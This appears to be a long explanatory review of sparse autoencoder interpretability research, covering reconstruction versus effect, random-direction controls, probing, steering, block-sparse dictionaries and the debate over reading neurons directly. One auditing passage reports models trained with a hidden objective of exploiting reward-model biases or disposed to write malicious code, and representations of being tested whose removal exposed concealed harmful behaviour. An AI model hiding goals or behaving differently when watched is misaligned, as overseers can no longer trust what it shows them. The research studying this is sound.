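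Dense features are a plausible source of dark matter. A latent that fires on nearly every token uses part of the sparsity budget each time, so leaving the feature in the residual may give a lower training loss. This is still a proposal because no one has isolated the dense component in a trained model.

Curved features are a possible but undemonstrated explanation for the apparent floor in the error. A circle produces no floor, because with one active latent, ten times as many directions cut the squared error about a hundredfold. Spheres in six to eight dimensions are harder to cover. With their measured exponent of 0.05, ten times as many latents would remove only 11% of the error, which could easily look like a floor over the range of sizes people train. However, Engels and colleagues did not measure how much of the residual comes from known manifolds.

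### Variance and effect

An SAE's loss weights every unit of variance equally, whether or not the network uses it. Explained variance is also a weak test of the idea that activations are sums of sparse features. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports a weekend experiment with k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster instead of a sum of features. The clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. StefanHex doesn't count this as evidence for or against SAEs.

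Many evaluations therefore put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much its predictions worsen. The results can make the reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the layer's activation set to zero, and 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss. But if loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05, a loss of 2.2 is what a model trained with about one seventh of the compute would have. Replies in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* discuss measuring the damage in compute. One commenter points out that the right scaling curve is hard to find and guesses that SAEs can be useful despite a large loss of effective compute.

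The clearest gap between variance and effect comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation h at that layer changes the final layer's activations at the same and later positions, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

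J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model has a matrix that turns final activations into token scores. Multiplying this matrix by J gives one row per token, and each row is a J-lens direction. Moving an activation along the row for "Paris" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "Paris" now or later. The J-space is the set of all combinations of a few of these directions with non-negative weights.

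Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that compares how much variance a component of an activation holds with how much it affects the model's output. The researchers took the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for a hundred other concepts. The best combination of 16 J-lens directions typically captured only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance. In a category-generation task, when they swapped this component for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, it appeared in only 5%.

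A reconstruction could therefore explain 93% of the variance and lose nearly everything that matters for this task. The large contrast is less surprising given that the method selects directions for their effect on which words the model produces. The remainder might matter more for a task that depended on grammar or line length. The study doesn't test whether SAEs lose the J-space component. It finds that a small fraction of SAE decoder directions align with the J-space, and that the others mostly represent syntax and bookkeeping.

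The opposite error has occurred in an SAE. Braun and colleagues found a direction with more variance than any other at its site that had no effect on the output after the first token of a text. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's outputs used two. A dense cluster of decoder directions can therefore reflect large variation in activations that the model does not use.

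### How well do random directions score?

Researchers have no list of a model's true features, so they judge dictionaries by indirect measures. One is automatic labelling, in which a language model describes a latent from the passages where it fires most strongly, and a second model uses the description to predict whether the latent fires on other passages. Another is sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few latents identify a known concept.

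Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs score on these measures when training cannot freely choose their directions. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some they froze the decoder or the encoder at random values, and in others they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The best restricted versions scored 0.87 on automatic labelling and 0.69 on probing with one latent, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for full training.

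The table gives further results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The last column reports a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as its language.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
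| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matches full training throughout. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which is poor at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the version that can move a little, which is worse at probing. Across all the layers, models and designs compared, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. In the other two layers tested, all versions scored close to 0.5 on editing, so only layer 12 is informative about editing.

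The decoder that stays near its random start is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can still partly align with features. If a latent starts in direction r, and f is a feature direction at right angles to r, the latent is allowed to move to 0.8r + 0.6f. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, nearly thirty times what is typical for random directions in this space. This partial alignment may be enough for editing, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

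The frozen decoder is a cleaner control. Its random directions contain no rings or clusters of related latents, yet a single latent identifies concepts nearly as well as in a trained dictionary. So a good one-latent probing score is not evidence that the shapes in a dictionary are meaningful. Reconstruction does depend on the broad shape of the cloud of directions. The frozen decoder explained 57% of the variance when its random directions had the same long and short axes as the activations, and 43% when they pointed equally in all directions.

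In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead. Labelling scores were similar for random and trained models across model sizes and layers, and other quality measures were broadly similar too.

### Tests that tell the difference

Harder tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Makelov and colleagues had already run one in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They used a well-studied GPT-2 small task in which a sentence names two people, repeats one name, and leaves the model to supply the other. They tested whether changing a few latents has the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a different sentence. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs with frozen random decoders did markedly worse on this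 test than trained ones. The task covers only one small circuit in one old model, but unlike a one-latent probe, it requires latents to match variables that the model uses.

Board games provide another such test, because the position of every piece is known. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a network that had learned chess from lists of moves, and on a copy with random weights. They scored how well a set of precise latents could reconstruct the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for the random one. Linear probes on the trained network reached 0.98, so the dictionaries recovered much, but not all, of what the network had learned about the board.

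The benchmarks vary in quality. Shi and colleagues summarise an audit by Chanin of six evaluations in SAEBench. Rerunning an evaluation on the same dictionary with a new random seed changed some probing scores by about 0.2% and one score for separating concepts by up to 23%. Only 7 of 34 versions of the metrics could reliably distinguish the SAE variants tested. On artificial data, a metric for removing misleading correlations ranked 11 of 35 trained dictionaries above a dictionary with the correct directions and exact latent values. Chanin recommends dropping this metric and a related one. Reconstruction error was the most precise measure in the audit, but it is weak evidence of whether the latents are right.

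### Can latents detect concepts better than a simple classifier?

SAEs could be used in practice to detect properties of a text from a model's activations, such as whether a headline comes from a front page. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they picked the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods used the raw activations, and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

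An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain information the activation lacks. The code can help only if its form makes the right rule easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage where learning is hard, with as few as two training examples, one class much rarer than the other, or up to half of the training labels flipped.

To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, they selected the one that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When data were plentiful and balanced, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result. Including them also brought no overall gain when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, validation data were unreliable,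 so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, the SAE probes often generalised worse.

Several known faults of SAEs could explain these results. A probe may lack information that ended up in the residual, or rely on a latent with gaps caused by absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues did not trace the failures to any of these faults, but they found that dictionary width made little difference, while larger L0 and more latents per probe helped. Because absorption gets worse with width, the small effect of width is some evidence against absorption as the main cause, although a probe with 128 latents could fill many of the gaps.

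These tests all start with a concept and labelled examples, which suits supervised methods. An SAE might be more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one version of this by using latents to look for wrong labels and misleading patterns in datasets. They found some, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results.

### Steering and the problem of labels

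*AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model judged each output from 0 to 2 on whether it was fluent, followed the instruction and contained the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Shi and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | Score |
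|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for the task | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |

SAEs came last of these four, but the difference in averages beat them for only 58.7% of concepts. SAEs were also at a disadvantage on the smaller model, because none was available for its chat version and the researchers used one trained on the base model.

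*AxBench* chose each latent by its automatic label. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled and selected latents differently, and SAE steering then did about as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes the model with a small set of extra weights, though it still did worse than prompting. Most of the poor result in *AxBench* therefore seems to come from choosing the wrong latents. The geometric explanation, that adding a single direction pushes an activation off its curve, may account for some of the remaining gap, but neither study tests it.

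Labels based on when a latent fires are a poor guide to what it does. In one of Anthropic's experiments, which used latents from a method related to SAEs, a language model was given a few latents with similar descriptions and had to pick the one that would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its ranking scored 0.457 when it was given only the passages on which the latents fired most strongly. Replacing word predictions with a list of the later latents that each latent affects improved the score from 0.446 to 0.381. There were only ten groups of latents, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

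Image generators provide stronger evidence that steering can fail because activations leave their normal range. Cassano and colleagues tested published methods that erase a concept from images by giving its latents negative values. At typical settings, between 45% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, and a judging model found visual faults in 43–61% of the images, compared with 1–2% for the unmodified generators. For one method, they then used the same latents only to find the affected patches and replaced those patches' embeddings another way, which reduced the share of faulty images from 57% to 16%. The latents had located the concept well enough, and most of the damage came from the size or direction of the edit. This kind of failure can happen even when a concept is straight, because an activation of abnormal length would still be a problem.

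### Successful uses

The most carefully controlled success is SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues for removing a misleading cue from a classifier. They trained a classifier to tell two professions apart on data in which gender always matched the profession. For Pythia-70M, a person then read descriptions of the 67 latents that influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 unrelated to profession. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 randomly chosen latents left it at 24%.

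In Gemma 2 2B, the same edit raised accuracy only from 18% to 50%, which is chance level. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations brought it to 93%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT needed no examples that go against the correlation between gender and profession, which someone with a biased dataset lacks. But the person using it had to know that gender was the misleading cue, and Marks and colleagues did not compare the edit with removing a direction fitted to gender.

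A single latent can also have a large effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test correctly, but only 48% when the researchers added a harmful intention to the prompts. Steering against one refusal latent raised its accuracy to 93%. This is strong evidence that the latent matters on those questions. The preliminary report includes no broad test of side effects, so it's unclear how the steering would affect other requests.

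Many researchers want interpretability to uncover a model's goals when its outputs don't reveal them, and auditing comes closer to this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports two such cases. One model had been trained to have a hidden objective of appealing to the biases of the reward models that score outputs during training. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" among that model's internal concepts. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers also found representations of being tested, and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed.

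Both misbehaving models had known faults, which are easier to find than unknown ones. Unlike an SAE, the method derives its directions from their average effect on the model's outputs and labels each with a vocabulary token from the start, which bears on the steering results. An SAE may find concepts that no single token names, but someone still has to work out what its latents mean and whether the model uses them.

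## What could replace a dictionary of single directions?

Proposals for replacing the ordinary SAE start from different diagnoses of its problems. Ordering the latents may be enough if the problem is that specific latents take over from general ones. If concepts are curved, each unit needs more than one dimension. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire traced the problems to an earlier assumption, that neurons could not be interpreted directly.

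### Putting the latents in order

A Matryoshka SAE computes its code in the usual way, but training scores several reconstructions of each activation at once. One might use only latents 1 to 2,000, the next latents 1 to 8,000, and the last the whole dictionary:

loss = ‖x − x̂(2,000)‖² + ‖x − x̂(8,000)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all)‖²

The usual sparsity penalty or limit also applies. A latent near the front of the list affects every term, so training puts latents that help on many inputs there and narrower ones near the back.

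In the earlier example, 10% of inputs contain a dog and a fifth of those dogs are labradors. In an ordinary SAE, the dog latent can be inactive on labradors because another latent reconstructs them alone, and this absorption lowers the average sum of latent values by 0.012. If the smallest portion contains the dog latent but not the labrador latent, absorption leaves that portion with no reconstruction of a labrador, and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. Since 2% of inputs are labradors, this adds 0.02 to the average reconstruction loss. Absorption then lowers the total loss only if the weight on the sparsity penalty is above about 1.7, far more than the 0.1 in the worked example of the circle.

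Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka design on Gemma 2 2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They found less absorption, better probing with a few latents and cleaner removal of single concepts, but slightly worse reconstruction.

Some loss of accuracy is built in. When a portion has to reconstruct labradors with the dog latent alone, its error is lowest if that latent tilts about 13 degrees towards "labrador", a fault called hedging. The reconstruction of a plain dog then misses about 5% of the activation's squared length unless another latent makes up the difference. The order puts general latents before specific ones, but it doesn't record that "labrador" belongs under "dog" and not under "Canada".

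Matching pursuit puts the order in the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder scores all the latents at once, whereas the SAE that Costa, Fel and colleagues proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses them one at a time:

1. Take the dot product of the unexplained part of the activation with every decoder direction.
2. Choose the latent with the largest product and set its value to that product.
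3. Subtract the latent's contribution, and repeat with what remains.

Suppose an activation is three times the direction for "dog" plus one times the direction for "labrador", and the dictionary also has a "wolf" direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to "dog". If the encoder reuses the decoder directions, the scores are 3 for dog, 1.8 for wolf and 1 for labrador. A TopK SAE with two active latents picks dog and wolf. Matching pursuit picks dog and subtracts it, leaving wolf with a score of 0 and labrador with a score of 1. An untied encoder could learn to correct for this overlap, but matching pursuit corrects for overlap with whichever latents it has already chosen.

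Costa and colleagues found that this method helps when concepts form a hierarchy in which the direction for a specific concept is perpendicular to that of its parent concept but may overlap with those of its siblings. In a model of images and text, the method also revealed structure that images and text share. No step can increase the error, so a user can stop after any number of steps.

However, choosing latents in sequence can still lead to absorption. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for "dog" and another pointing midway between "dog" and "labrador". If the two features are equally strong, the midway latent scores higher on a labrador and accounts for the whole activation in one step, so the dog latent stays inactive. The procedure is also slower, since 41 active latents take 41 rounds. A better solver alone may not help much either. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried a similar solver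 on fixed dictionaries and it helped only slightly, so most of any benefit would have to come from training the dictionary and the solver together.

### Letting one unit hold a whole shape

Both designs still split a circle across several latents, because each latent adds a multiple of one direction. SpaDE changes where latents fire, but its decoder also adds up single vectors. Grouping latents after training, as in the Ising method, can put the circle back together. *Structuring Sparsity* (Goodfire, June 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, which build in the groups from the start.

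A block is a fixed group of decoder directions, and the reconstruction is a sum over blocks:

x̂ = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + …

Each W is now a matrix with, say, three columns, and each z is a list of three numbers, which may be negative. The ideal objective is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of blocks with any nonzero entry).

An active block counts the same toward sparsity whether it uses one of its directions or all of them. One block of two directions can therefore reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, while an ordinary SAE with one active latent always leaves some error, however many directions it has.

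*Structuring Sparsity* derives this objective from an assumption about how activations arise. Each block is on with probability p. When it is on, it contributes a point drawn evenly from a ball of radius R in its own flat subspace, and the activation is the sum of these points plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The most probable code for a given activation is then the one that minimises the objective, with

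λ = σ² ln[V(1 − p)/p],

where V is the volume of the ball. For example, with two-dimensional blocks, R = 1, p = 0.01 and σ² = 0.01, λ is about 0.057. If the blocks don't overlap, switching one on is then worthwhile only if its contribution is longer than about 0.34. The rarer the concept, the more evidence the method requires.

The derivation matches blocks to filled balls, and a circle is only a thin curve inside such a ball, so a block can contain the circle without specifying its shape. To see the shape, a researcher collects the block's contributions over many inputs and plots their principal components. The length of z measures how strongly the concept is present, and the plotted position shows which version of it is present, such as Tuesday among the days of the week. The individual entries of z mean little, because rotating the directions within a block leaves the reconstruction and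 the penalty unchanged.

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is impractical, so the paper tries three approximations. The first keeps the k blocks with the longest z. The second, the Grassmannian version, does the same but requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular and reuses them in the encoder. The third, based on an older statistical method, the group lasso, shortens every z by a fixed amount and drops those that reach zero, so a circle would shrink but keep its shape.

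### Results in vision models

The researchers first tested the idea on artificial sums of circles, spheres, tori and single directions. They matched each shape to one block and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored 0.53. Part of the gap comes from the measure itself, because no single direction can explain more than half of a circle's variance. An SAE would score badly on a circle even if a group of its latents reconstructed it perfectly.

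Like blocks, MFA's units are multi-dimensional, but MFA treats each activation as coming from one component instead of a sum of several. It scored 0.38 on the same test, and adding up its components raised the score to 0.88. So multi-dimensional units are not enough, and the method also has to let several be present at once.

The researchers took real activations from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Because reconstruction always improves as blocks get larger, they compared block sizes by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The count includes which blocks are on, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

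Much of the saving comes from using fewer bits to specify which units are active. Choosing 40 active latents from 16,384 takes about 401 bits. If the same latents come in blocks of four, choosing 10 active blocks from 4,096 takes about 98. When explaining 80% of the variance, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and the block size needing the fewest bits was between two and four. The researchers chose 80% because classification and segmentation hardly suffered when they coarsened the activations to that level, although estimating depth required 90%. However, rounding affects everything alike, so these tests don't show the effect of a dictionary that reaches 80% but omits a rare concept altogether.

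Even when blocks had 16 directions available, their average stable rank (the total variance divided by the variance along the widest axis) levelled off near three. This measure gives little weight to narrow axes, so a visual concept may have more than three dimensions. In the paper's example from Inception-v1, one block stayed active for curves of every orientation, which the network's neurons and an SAE's latents both divide among many units. As the orientation makes one full turn, the block's contribution circles once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If each plane's variance is split evenly between its two axes, the stable rank is about 3.4, but capturing 89% of the variance takes six dimensions. A three-dimensional block would have to drop the finer variation or leave it to other blocks.

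The plane with two turns helps explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. Neurons that took their input mainly from that plane would respond this way.

Blocks did better than single directions on other tests with DINOv3. The best single block identified image classes more accurately at every sparsity level, and the gap grew with block size. With 64 active units, maps of where concepts fired were about five times smoother for blocks of four than for single directions. Some of this smoothness is expected, since a unit that covers more of a concept switches on and off less often between neighbouring patches.

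In the most convincing example, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models lit from different angles and looked for blocks whose output varied with the light. One block tracked the object's brightness and another the amount of shadow, regardless of the object. The researchers selected these blocks using the same renders, so a close fit was likely, but a block that responded to only one object would not have qualified. In the image generator SDXL, setting a block to values that it takes on real inputs gradually changed a pretzel or a hat. The evidence for this is mainly sample images.

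None of this solves the problem of block size. A block that is too small splits the concept, while unrelated concepts can share one that is too large without added penalty. One size for the whole dictionary will be wrong for some concepts, because Arabic script may need one dimension and the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six. The researchers themselves suspect that blocks are a poor match for language and video, where structure also unfolds over time. This is a serious limitation because most of the curves that motivated the method come from language models.

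*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) moves further away from single directions. It proposes a bilinear autoencoder whose latents are quadratic functions of the activation. For a circle centred on the origin in the plane of perpendicular unit directions u and v, the function (u·x)² + (v·x)² has the same value at every point on the circle, so one latent can detect all of it. Researchers can also tell which shape a latent detects from its weights, without looking at the inputs on which it fires. But the latent's value alone doesn't give the position on the circle, and the work is at an early stage, with much less evidence than there is for blocks.

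### The case for reading neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the search for better dictionaries rests on a mistake. Cammarata helped discover the curve detectors in Inception-v1 and co-authored *Structuring Sparsity*. His essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, concludes that most neurons make sense as they are and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

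Part of that evidence was a circuit in Inception-v1 in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it where there was room. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also now thinks that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape they share.

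He also retrained Inception-v1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he estimates that 99–100% are in the retrained version. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. They did not have neurons that combined unrelated things, as the toy models of superposition would suggest when space runs out.

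His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take large positive or negative values, so he counts each sign separately as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls many of the apparent exceptions "recursive generalization". For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

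These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. One neuron responds to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and says he kept a number mainly because early readers wanted one. He also compares his result with one from 2023, when an OpenAI project he had started rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the two results differ in model, tools and standard.

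The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses more explicit tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

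They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens.

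The simulation result is the most valuable of these because it tests whether a description captures the information the model uses from the neuron. Random text is an easy contrast because a description of a Titanic neuron only has to rule out passages unrelated to ships. Passages about other shipwrecks would be a harder test.

Random directions are another control, and Tigges and colleagues include a set of them in their study of modes. If the strongest activations along any direction tend to share a theme, a tidy description doesn't show that neurons are special. The 95% and 73% figures are not compared with results for random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries that training could not fully adjust scored almost as well on automatic labelling as fully trained ones. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that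 many methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and that researchers should test findings against explicit alternatives. Auditors could rate real neurons and random mixtures of neurons without knowing which were which.

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if customers think networks can be understood. But it published the work on blocks, which treats neurons as a fragmented view of something larger, so its commercial interest doesn't favour neurons in particular.

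### Evidence from outside the company

Arora and colleagues had already found one reason neurons looked worse than SAE latents in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons used the coordinates of a layer's output, after a matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, the researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B could choose between singular and plural verbs almost as well as the full model using about 200 neurons, with all the others held at their average values. This result shows that few neurons matter for this task, but not that each has a simple meaning.

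In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the same contribution on two prompts that seem unrelated. It promotes "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Among the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They interpreted contributions with the J-lens, which could miss a concept that no token names.

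Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that in practical tests, neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering but usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. SAE latents also failed to beat simple classifiers, and unlike neurons, they require training.

SAE latents did better than neurons in older comparisons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a version of Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, automatic scoring rated 100 random SAE latents as significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons. When people inspected 50 of each, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The "John" neuron would also fail such an inspection, which weakens the evidence against neurons, but we don't know how many of the neurons that failed have a similar explanation.

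### Objections

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives the most detailed reply so far, which concerns sparsity. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token when their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a one-line description, explaining one token in the largest model would take about 286,000 lines, too many for a person to read.

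The 92.2% figure also excludes a group of neurons that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included this group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%, though ranking all neurons together lowered this to 12%. The 2.9% is equivalent to losing over 40% of the training compute, by the scaling rule from the earlier example of SAE reconstructions.

Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron that receives only the tokens sent to its expert has fewer chances to respond to something unrelated. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with ordinary k-means clustering made neurons look almost as selective as routing did. inneratom-ai has not yet checked the model that Goodfire used, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have a single function. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine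 the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the results hold for those labs' unpublished architectures.

Other researchers doubt that much would follow even if the figures are right. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. *Media Monitor* also cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Cammarata himself accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

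### What would happen to the geometry?

Neurons are already a dictionary of directions. Each neuron adds its value times a fixed vector to the activation that passes between layers, much as a latent does to an SAE's reconstruction. Unlike an SAE's vectors, these are learned when the network itself is trained, and their weighted sum equals the layer's output exactly. Once the network is trained, there is no L0 to choose and no random seed to vary.

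If neurons are the right units inside a layer, dictionaries trained there should mostly recover them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports this for transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer of neurons with a larger and sparser set of latents. Many of their latents closely match single neurons, and most of the variation between random seeds occurs among the others. Some of the latents that recur across seeds might therefore be neurons, although this may not hold for SAEs trained on other activations.

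Most of the geometry measured so far comes from the activations passed between layers, where superposition would remain even if individual neurons were legible. Gemma 2 2B has about 240,000 neurons that all write into the same 2,304 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) likewise expects something like superposition between layers, where there is much more need for compression, but not among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, the circles and clusters would be unaffected, but the original reason for training dictionaries on neurons would no longer hold.

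It would also change how we interpret tiling. When an SAE cuts a circle into patches, the patches may be an artefact of its loss, but the curve detectors in Inception-v1 are patches that the network itself learned. We can describe this network in terms of neurons, with the patches as the working parts and the circle as a summary of them, or in terms of blocks, with the circle as the concept that the neurons sample. Both can be correct because a network can store a continuous quantity between layers and process it with neurons that each respond to part of its range.

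### What would count as an explanation?

Suppose a model correctly completes "Three days after Monday is". An explanation using an ordered dictionary would name the active latents, perhaps a general one for weekdays and specific ones for Monday and Thursday. The explanation would succeed if the general latent fired on every weekday and changing the specific ones changed the answer. But it could still need a separate entry for each of the 49 combinations of day and number.

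If the dictionary contained shapes, the explanation would be a position on a circle and a rotation by three sevenths of a full turn. One rule would then cover all 49 cases, and researchers could test it by moving the position. A block represents the circle, but researchers would still need to find what performs the rotation.

A neuron-based explanation would list the neurons that combine "three" with "Monday" and those that promote "Thursday". It would succeed if the model still answered correctly when values simulated from the neurons' descriptions replaced their real values. This is the most demanding standard, since the descriptions must be accurate enough to stand in for the neurons. The explanation could also show that the model has memorised the 49 answers and does not use the circle.

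A list of neurons would still leave out some computations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the character count with the line width, the weights of its attention heads contain the rotation that lines up the two curves. A list of neurons omits that rotation, and a pair of blocks would contain only the curves.
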